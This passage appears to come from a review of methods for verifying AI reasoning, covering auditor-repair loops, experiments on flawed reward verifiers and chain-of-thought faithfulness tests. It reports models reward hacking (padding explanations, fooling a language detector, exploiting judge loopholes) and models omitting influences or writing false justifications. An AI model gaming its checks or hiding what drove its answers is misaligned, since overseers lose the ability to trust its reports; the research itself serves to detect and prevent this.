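An auditor next examines each step in light of the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence. It looks for six kinds of violation: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisation. For each violation, it records the step and a condition that a repair must meet. The repair then tries to minimise

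$$\text{number of unmet conditions} + \lambda \times \text{size of the edit}$$

so that sound steps stay as they were. The cycle repeats until the auditor finds nothing wrong, for at most ten rounds.

In one example, the task is to find an arena's seating capacity. One candidate guesses 3,700 from a range of 3,500–4,000, and the auditor flags an unjustified inference. Another names the right arena but cites no sentence that gives its capacity. The repairs replace the guess with a figure from a retrieved source and attach the supporting sentence.

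### Fewer violations, but little change in accuracy

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. In the debate method, several agents discuss a question before settling on an answer. The last two columns give the share of trajectories in which the auditor found no violations, which the team reports for only three of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Exact match: step by step | Exact match: debate | Exact match: SAVeR | No violations: debate | No violations: SAVeR |
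|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.3 | 43.1 | 43.7 | 36.7% | 81.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 44.2 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 30.9 | 31.8 | 26.2% | 69.4% |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 36.6 | 37.1 | – | – |
| Quoref | 33.2 | 36.3 | 37.2 | – | – |
| FEVER | 55.9 | 60.7 | 61.1 | – | – |

SAVeR is clearly more accurate than a single chain of reasoning but about as accurate as debate. Its advantage over the single chain probably comes from generating several candidates and choosing among them. The audit and repair don't explain it, since exact match on HotpotQA was slightly higher without repair (44.0), although only 33.7% of trajectories were then free of violations.

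The drop in violations is much larger, and on all six datasets the auditor ended up flagging a smaller share of steps with SAVeR than with debate. But this result is harder to interpret, because SAVeR edits its reasoning until an auditor flags nothing more, and Yuan and colleagues then scored every method with the same auditing protocol. As with VERITAS, showing that the reasoning improved by any other standard would require an independent scorer.

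Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the audit also relies on the underlying language model. The model writes the candidates, finds the violations and makes the repairs, while exact calculation is used only for steps such as selecting the pair. Their objection to voting therefore applies to the audit too, since a model that makes a hidden assumption may not notice it when checking. *CheckRLM* (2026) reduces this dependence by checking factual claims in the reasoning against external knowledge and correcting only those that conflict with it.

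SAVeR uses "faithfulness" mostly to mean grounding and sound inference. Repair could even reduce causal faithfulness. If the model guesses an answer and a repair adds a supporting sentence without changing the answer, the final text justifies the answer better but no longer describes how the model reached it.

### Choosing between them

| | EG-VAR | SAVeR |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions about single tables with prepared lifts | Any written reasoning |
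| Main cost | Preparing each source (63 lifts for one table of country populations) | Repeated model calls for every question |
| When a check keeps failing | Abstains | Can still act on the belief, with a penalty for remaining violations |
| Guarantee | The answer follows from recorded tool results, given the translation and lifts | None |

EG-VAR's preparation is worthwhile when many questions draw on the same source, so the method suits financial databases and official registers, particularly where a wrong figure would do more harm than no answer. It would be hard to use on the museum page about the ferries, because someone would first have to turn the sentence into structured data, which requires the same kind of judgement that EG-VAR is meant to keep out of its proofs.

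SAVeR can work directly with the museum page, or with a question that combines several articles. Even if each audit and each repair took only one model call, a question could need 44 calls, which is too many for a simple lookup. SAVeR makes more sense before an expensive or hard-to-reverse step, with a person reviewing the result where errors would be serious. Its benefit there is still unproven, because all six datasets test question answering or claim checking, not whether the repairs prevent bad actions.

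## An experiment with a known right answer: what agents learn from flawed verifiers

VERITAS's results with an undelayed bonus could reflect either better reasoning or reward hacking, because nobody could compute how faithful the agent's thoughts were. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute the true score of every explanation. They damaged the verifier in seven ways, trained a model against each version, and measured how far that version's scores moved from the true ones.

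### Explanations that a program can grade

The task concerns access rules for AI agents. A program called a gate receives a request described by ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination, and applies an ordered list of rules to decide whether to allow or block it. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. The model receives the request, the rules and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

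A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. For example, suppose a gate blocks credentials sent to a public domain and also blocks any intern who has not logged in. If an intern who has not logged in tries to send credentials to a public domain, the credentials and the domain together form one minimal sufficient reason for the block, and the role and login status together form another.

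Let $E$ be the set of features an explanation cites, and $R$ the set of features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason $m$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall uses the best-matching reason because one complete reason is enough. An explanation that cites the credentials and the domain scores 1 on all three measures. One that cites the credentials and the role has precision 1 but recall 0.5, because it gives half of each reason. Its F1 is 0.67. The exact reward is F1 minus penalties for being too long or stating the wrong decision.

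### How padding earns full marks

One of the damaged verifiers scores only sufficiency, a standard measure in research on explanations. It gives full marks if the cited features fix the decision and partial credit if they come close. Late in training against this verifier, the model explained a blocked email by citing eight features, only three of which mattered. Precision was 3/8, or 0.375, and recall was 1, so

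$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

The sufficiency verifier gave the explanation 1.00. If all three relevant features are needed, it also ranks this padded explanation above a better one that leaves out a single feature:

| Explanation cites | Precision | Recall | True score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three relevant features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Below 1 |
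| All three and five irrelevant ones | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

Citing all ten features always earns full marks, because holding every feature fixed guarantees the same decision. A model that is unsure which features matter therefore scores best by citing all of them. MedAgent-R1's gate has a similar gap, since it would pass a summary padded with well-supported but irrelevant claims.

### Auditing a verifier before training

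Arunkumar and colleagues audited each verifier on template explanations whose cited features they controlled. Some were precise, while others were padded, incomplete or about irrelevant features. The audit measures selection error, which is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, the verifier scores the worse one higher. Ties count as half, so a verifier that can't tell good explanations from bad ones has a selection error of about 0.5. The audit also measures the average gap between the verifier's score and the true score. The team calls a verifier optimistic if this gap is positive, meaning that it overrates explanations, and pessimistic if it is negative.

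They then trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, for 150 steps against each verifier. The model had already learned the task from examples and started with a true score of 0.731. The last column gives the true score after training, on 96 requests to gates that the model had not seen. Two numbers mean two runs:

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Average gap | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
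| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads whether each feature is cited 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
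| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Judge model | Claude Haiku identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised the true score to about 0.87 on average. The flawed verifiers led to four different outcomes.

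Training with the sufficiency verifier led to hacking. The model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier gave it 0.940. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations did not get longer, so a length check would have missed this padding. The recall-only verifier had much the same effect.

The outcome-only verifier gave the model little to learn from, because the prompt states the gate's decision and almost every explanation repeats it correctly and earns the full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight attempts received the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing. Its final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of its starting score. This is an extreme case, because most outcome rewards apply to questions that the model has to answer for itself. MedAgent-R1's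 outcome-only agent still got about a quarter of its questions wrong, so it kept receiving a signal.

**Dilution.** More noise did more damage, though most of the damage had already occurred at 15%. These rates apply to each feature separately, so with ten features, at least one is misread in about 40% of explanations at a 5% rate and about 80% at a 15% rate. Dilution also depended on a stable training method. In an earlier version that didn't limit the size of updates, the model trained with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

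**The verifier with outdated rules did little or no harm.** Its average scores near the end of training were 0.619 and 0.458, far below the true ones. But training compares attempts with one another, as in GRPO, so a verifier that scores attempts too low can still train an agent well if it ranks them correctly.

The judge model also did no measurable harm, but its job was easy. Claude Haiku only listed the features that each explanation cited, and a program then compared the list with the exact reasons. The judge in VERITAS had to decide for itself whether a thought used the evidence properly. One run with an easier task is weak evidence about judges like that.

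### Why overrating did more harm than underrating

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average true score under the exact reward, 0.871, minus the true score under the flawed verifier. In these runs it roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that provided any signal. The best fit for $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate, so the same amount of ranking error did about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier was optimistic.

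Their explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn to produce. Each reward makes that behaviour more common, which leads to more rewards. A pessimistic verifier marks down good explanations, which wastes some of the training signal but doesn't reinforce bad behaviour.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the direction of an error from its predictability. All the pessimistic verifiers with large selection errors made random errors, while all the optimistic ones made consistent errors. This matters because a policy can only learn to exploit errors that it can predict. The asymmetry also concerns damage per unit of ranking error, not total damage. The verifier with 30% noise did about as much total damage (0.230) as the sufficiency verifier in its worse run (0.232).

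The sign of the gap also depends on which explanations the audit uses. The judge model underrated the templates on average, but it overrated the policy's own explanations at the start of training, giving them 0.884 when their true average was 0.731. If the judge model had counted as optimistic, the formula would have predicted damage of about 0.13, but the actual damage was 0.006.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that direction matters. They built predictable errors of both kinds into an exact checker for arithmetic. When the checker consistently rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with a clean checker. Even a checker that rejected every answer written in English mostly delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and another found a way to fool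 the language detector.

Consistent false acceptances were much worse. When the checker accepted answers that were roughly right, almost every attempt soon passed, so the training signal disappeared and accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy plateaued if the word tended to appear in good solutions, but collapsed if it tended to appear in bad ones and was common enough at the start.

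The damage a verifier's errors do depends on more than their direction, though. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics, in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances.

Overrating is still common in practice. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a language model as a checker of answers to olympiad problems. Nearly every answer it rejected was wrong, but it caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers. The paper therefore treats rejections as reliable and accepted answers as not yet disproved.

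### What replicated

The team repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, a second base model and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage exceeded twice its standard error. Each time, the model cited more features than it did under the exact reward. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of ranking error, by a factor of 3.2 (uncertainty interval 1.0 to 10.5). The direction of the asymmetry therefore replicated, but its size remains unknown.

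The amount of damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. In one case, the formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the team measured 0.084. The team ruled out several technical explanations, including the number of trainable weights and the numerical precision.

About half of the difference comes from the comparison runs. In the closest repetition, the exact reward raised the true score only to about 0.80 instead of 0.87, so there was less improvement to lose. The sufficiency verifier also left the model at about 0.72 instead of 0.65.

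The padding carried over to real policies. The team converted 14 public access policies into gates and tested the models on five of them. The model trained on sufficiency cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. It also had the highest average F1 of any model, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. These policies have few features, so citing them all lowers precision only slightly. The "true" score is exact only in that a program computes it without error, and it can still reward padding when most of the available features are relevant.

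The study only used models with up to about four billion parameters, because an eight-billion-parameter model did not fit on the team's hardware. All the evidence of damage comes from one family of synthetic gates. When the team trained on the real policies, the task was so easy that most steps gave no signal, and none of the measured damage was distinguishable from zero.

The score compares an explanation with the rule that the gate applied, not with the model's own computation. The gate made the decision and the prompt stated it, so a perfect explanation shows that the model identified the right features, but not how it did so. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of grounding than of causal faithfulness, even though the team calls its measure "causal".

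### Are imperfect verifiers good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short programs and corrupted the test results used to reward it. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for some groups of attempts. The final score was within one percentage point of the score without noise when 20% of groups were reversed, and within about two points when 30% were. The uncertainty intervals allow for larger losses.

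This kind of noise is unusually easy to tolerate. Reversing every reward in a group simply changes the sign of every advantage. If it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

When noise reverses all the verdicts on 20% of questions, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. But a real verifier would rarely reverse all its verdicts on a question. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10% of the verdicts on individual attempts, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing all the verdicts on 10% of questions lowered it only to 0.891.

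The errors were also new each time a question came up, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots, but they also tried two judge models as verifiers, in one run each. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. Training with a four-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. That peak is still well above the untrained model's 0.487, so whether the smaller judge was "good enough" depends on the alternative.

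Lasting errors have had mixed effects. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that training on incorrect reference answers left mathematics models 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than training on clean data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on tests that accept some wrong programs with training on repaired tests. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies.

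Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, which fits the results of Arunkumar and colleagues. The sufficiency verifier and the one with 15% noise had similar selection errors (0.209 and 0.192), but only the first led the model to pad. The review also describes a direct test of process rewards, in which researchers trained a policy against a model that scores reasoning steps and then rephrased the policy's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the policy had learned was a style of writing that scored well.

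Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest a reason for the mixed results. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, and in others it was the same for all 64. The checker made the same number of errors in both cases. Before training, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. After training, that share was 2.5% when the wrong answers were all different and 16% when they were the same.

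This happens because all questions share the model's weights. Rewarding a particular wrong answer on one question makes it more likely on others too, and rejecting it on any question makes it less likely again. An error accepted on few questions therefore tends to die out, while one accepted on most questions can spread. The rise to 16% was within the margin of error, but at a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points in the runs with a common wrong answer.

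Padding is an error of the common kind because the sufficiency verifier accepts it on every request. Attaching fabricated support to a right answer is the same kind of error under an outcome reward. Li and colleagues did not study citations, but the mechanism they describe might help explain why fabrication spread in MedAgent-R1's outcome-only agent.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

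The audit by Arunkumar and colleagues examines the verifier before training and includes a short trial to measure how often rewards within a group are all the same. But a policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the behaviour that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore measured how often the starting policy produced the triggering pattern for each known flaw in a judge model, and how often the judge accepted that pattern. They multiplied the two rates to get the flaw's "exposure".

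Suppose a training step has 256 responses. If one pattern appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A second pattern that appears in 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first should take over sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge each time it appears.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only response in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. On easy problems, correct answers also earn rewards, so the trick gets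 little advantage.

The method works only for patterns that someone has already listed. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training, because the model almost never produced them naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses). Padding did not have to be planted, because the model trained by Arunkumar and colleagues already cited five or six features per explanation at the start. It could easily learn to cite more for a higher reward.

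An audit before training may also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Watching the training run can't fully make up for this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone can't show whether the answers a verifier accepts are correct. If the verifier accepts the same answers, training produces the same responses, rewards and updates whether all of those answers are correct or some are wrong, so no analysis of the record could tell the two cases apart.

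The proof assumes that nobody knows anything else about which answers are correct. But a developer who suspected padding could have noticed the rising number of cited features. To find flaws that nobody suspects, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small model and a deliberately incomplete checker. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised that to only 97.2%.

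Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing their faulty checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had plateaued, but the runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Where developers know the flaw, they can fix the verifier itself. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model must find a general rule that explains labelled examples. Their basic checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels, so a model could pass by listing them. A stricter checker first renamed the objects in the examples, which leaves a general rule valid but makes a list useless. They trained two copies of a model, one with each checker. Among outputs that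 passed the basic checker, the share that failed the stricter one grew during training for the copy trained with the basic checker and stayed close to zero for the other.

The equivalent fix for explanations is to penalise irrelevant reasons, as the precision term in the exact reward does. This is simple when a program can list every relevant feature, but a search agent's verifier would first have to identify which retrieved facts matter to the answer.

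## Testing whether the stated reasoning and the evidence drive the answer

Even a verifier that could identify exactly which retrieved facts mattered would only be comparing one text with another. Suppose two agents write the same accurate account of the ferries' dates, but only one would have changed its answer if the museum page had swapped the dates. Any verifier that only reads their trajectories has to give them the same score.

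Telling the two agents apart takes an intervention, and it matters whether the intervention changes the reasoning or the evidence. The evidence can influence an answer even if the written reasoning doesn't. For example, an agent might take the dates from the page, settle on its answer, and then write an explanation that has no effect on that answer. Researchers therefore test the reasoning and the evidence separately. They also add influences of their own and check whether the reasoning mentions them.

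### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether ordinary outcome rewards teach a model to rely on what it writes. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), depends on interrupting the model. They cut the reasoning off after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability it gives after all $T$ tokens. Then

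$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when $p_k$ and $p_T$ are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Some invented cases show how the score behaves. In each, the model becomes certain of its answer once it has written the decisive sentence:

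| Question | Probability of the answer before the decisive sentence | Position of that sentence | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Alder enter service? | 0 | Halfway through | 0.50 |
| When did the Alder enter service? | 0 | A tenth of the way through | 0.10 |
| Which ferry came first? | 0.5 | Halfway through | 0.16 |
| Which ferry came first? | 1 | Anywhere | 0 |

The model needed its reasoning in the first three cases, but two of them scored low. In one, most of the text came after the decisive sentence, and in the other, a guess was right half the time. CIR is therefore safest for comparing the same model on the same task before and after training.

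Cutting text away tests whether the model needed its reasoning, not whether it would have followed different reasoning. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer depends only on the question. A model that already knows the correct year is 1931 might still answer "1941" after writing that false date in its reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. A program first deletes every exact copy of the answer from the text. A verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, then derives an answer from the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier's two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

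Under that formula, reasoning so vague that the verifier finds no answer either time would score 1. The reported scores for vague reasoning are close to 0, so presumably the team counted such cases as failures, or the verifier usually found some answer when it had the question. SR would also work poorly for the ferry question, because deleting "Alder" leaves a text in which something dates from 1931 and the Birch dates from 1935, and only a reader who had the question could name the missing ferry.

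### What outcome rewards did to the reasoning

Yu and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward to train four models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. For the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. In an extreme case, a Llama model's reasoning on a number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the template in its instructions.

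The team then trained another copy of the Qwen model to answer directly, without reasoning. The reasoning model was about five points less accurate than this copy on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on tasks where either score ended high. This is good evidence that the low scores identify tasks on which the reasoning contributed little. It also explains why the outcome reward didn't improve the reasoning text on those tasks, since better reasoning would not have earned more reward.

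Outcome rewards probably did help on tasks that the model could learn only by reasoning. CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In a separate run on the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose by almost that much, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

But reasoning can score highly and still be wrong. One problem from the MATH run asks for the area of the region above $y = |x|$ and below $y = 3 - |x|$. This region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues present the trained model's reasoning as clearer and more detailed. It describes the wrong shape, even though a reader could recover the answer from it and the model may have relied on it.

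### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried showing the model good reasoning before the reinforcement learning began. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had fallen close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if for a student. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the final answers. The scores after the later reinforcement learning were approximately:

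| Example solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. The model had apparently been able to use written steps on these puzzles, but the outcome reward alone had not led it to do so.

The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with the same weight as a right answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, and rewarding one measure generally raised the other. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the team tried a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question.

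CIR has a different weakness as a reward. A policy can raise its CIR by putting the decisive sentence last or by getting worse at answering early, and neither change makes the stated reasons more accurate.

### Editing a step

Changing what the reasoning says gives a more direct test of whether the model follows it. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) applied this test to an agent built on GPT-4o. After the agent had answered a question, a language model inverted the logic of its first reasoning step, and the agent continued from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the similarity $S$ of the two answers from 0 to 1, which gives a faithfulness score of

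$$\phi = 1 - S$$

An answer that hardly changes after a substantial edit counts as a violation. These were the results:

| Type of question | Average faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the step was edited to deny that people cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost the same as before ($S = 0.97$). Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the agent decides from stored knowledge and writes its reasoning to justify the answer.

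The difference between facts and mathematics is plausible, and it fits Yu and colleagues' finding that reasoning matters most where the model can't answer correctly without it. The exact rates are less trustworthy because Khanzadeh describes 500 questions in the set-up but 30 reasoning traces in the results, and 30 traces are too few to produce those three percentages.

### Self-correction or indifference?

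An unchanged answer may only mean that the agent noticed the error. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction and returned to its original view in later steps, and calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. That seems too harsh, because an agent that rejects the false step, writes that human emissions are the main cause of warming and answers accordingly may well be following its written reasoning. Since $\phi$ compares only the two answers, it can't distinguish this agent from one that ignored everything it wrote.

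Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that such recoveries are normal. They took problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved (600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic) and edited each model's own reasoning at five points. The seven kinds of edit included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and unrelated text. Each model then continued from the edited reasoning eight times per edit. On most problems, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts.

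Normally, about 15% of the sentences in the models' reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, when the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model objected that the rule was "not quite right" and went back to the problem.

Given these results, an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. The results don't show that the reasoning was faithful either, because the models could already solve every problem and may have been able to solve some without any reasoning.

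Other results from the same experiments show more clearly that the text affects the answer. Paraphrasing a model's reasoning kept its content but removed much of the doubt, and the share of later sentences expressing doubt fell to about 8%. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Adding "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic raised by about 20 percentage points the share of logic problems that the models usually solved. So part of the text's influence came from its tone, which a reader looking for the stated reasons would miss.

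A fairer version of Khanzadeh's test would also examine what the agent writes after the edit. Suppose a researcher changes the Alder's date from 1931 to 1941 in an agent's reasoning, while the museum page stays the same:

| What the agent writes next | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Birch came first | The Birch | The agent followed the date in its reasoning |
| The page actually gives 1931, so the Alder came first | The Alder | The agent corrected its reasoning from the evidence |
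| The Alder came first | The Alder | The date in the reasoning did not drive the answer |

Project Ariadne would count the last two cases as violations, but only the last suggests that the agent ignored its stated reason. Even there, the agent may have corrected the date without writing that it did.

### Hiding the evidence

Interventions on the evidence have a similar problem, because an agent that loses one source may find another. If a researcher deletes the museum page, a search agent might find the same dates in a newspaper and give the same answer, even though it had relied on the deleted page. Chen and colleagues avoided this with MedAgent-R1 by replacing every search result.

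Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, encountered the problem with an agent that reads chest X-rays and estimates the probability that an image shows a condition such as an enlarged heart. The agent can call a tool that returns a confidence score and, in some cases, the region of the image that the score is based on. The team first tried an ordinary masking test on the tool, hiding the region it had picked and measuring how far its score fell. The score didn't fall at all, because the tool picked the next most suggestive region instead.

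They then tested the whole agent on 77 cases in which it had used the tool's evidence. They hid the region the agent had used and measured the change in its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not), so lower is better. The score rose from 0.441 to 0.470, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence was causally integral to the agent's decisions.

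This is weak support for such a strong conclusion. An agent that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, and this one did worse than that even before the masking. When the researchers tested the whole agent, they also did not hide a different region of the same size for comparison, so the rise of 0.029 might reflect damage to the image in general. They tested the version of the agent that took its evidence from a source described elsewhere in the paper as "non-visual", so it is unclear how hiding part of the image would remove that evidence.

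The test should also have measured how far each estimate moved, in either direction, instead of the change in error. If the agent had relied on a misleading region, hiding it would have made the estimates more accurate, and the score would have improved because the evidence had mattered.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Editing a stated reason can't reveal a reason the model never stated. To study omissions, researchers plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In April 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For hints saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average,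 so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The rates depend a lot on the hints and the questions. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a different set of hints and found that R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Anthropic also tested whether outcome rewards would help. The researchers expected that training on hard mathematics and coding problems would make the model use its reasoning more and therefore report its influences more often. The reporting rate rose at first, with relative gains of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and much more training did not raise it.

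In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. A reward that depends only on the answer does not encourage models to disclose a shortcut they used to reach it.

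Models also omit influences on their answers from their reasoning when no hint has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) describe work by Arcuschin and others that automatically finds input features that change a model's decisions but never appear in its reasoning.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

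Most hint experiments put the cue in the user's message, but a search agent gets most of its information from tools. Gema and colleagues therefore presented the same cue both in the user's message and through tools. Each cue revealed a user preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, and the model had to respond on a related matter, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Some cues summarized the preference plainly, while others were raw emails, notes or browsing records from which the model had to infer it.

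The team tested 15 open models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. They looked for more than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. If a share $f$ of all answers follow the cue, and the reasoning records the decision in a share $v$ of those, the share that follow it silently is

$$f(1-v)$$

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions the decision to follow it in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the cue with no mention of that decision in the reasoning.

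Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in $v$ ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Silent following was 3 to 21 points more common with tool cues. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information did not reliably fix the problem. The gap between how often they silently followed tool cues and how often they silently followed user cues narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models silently followed cues in the user's message more often than before.

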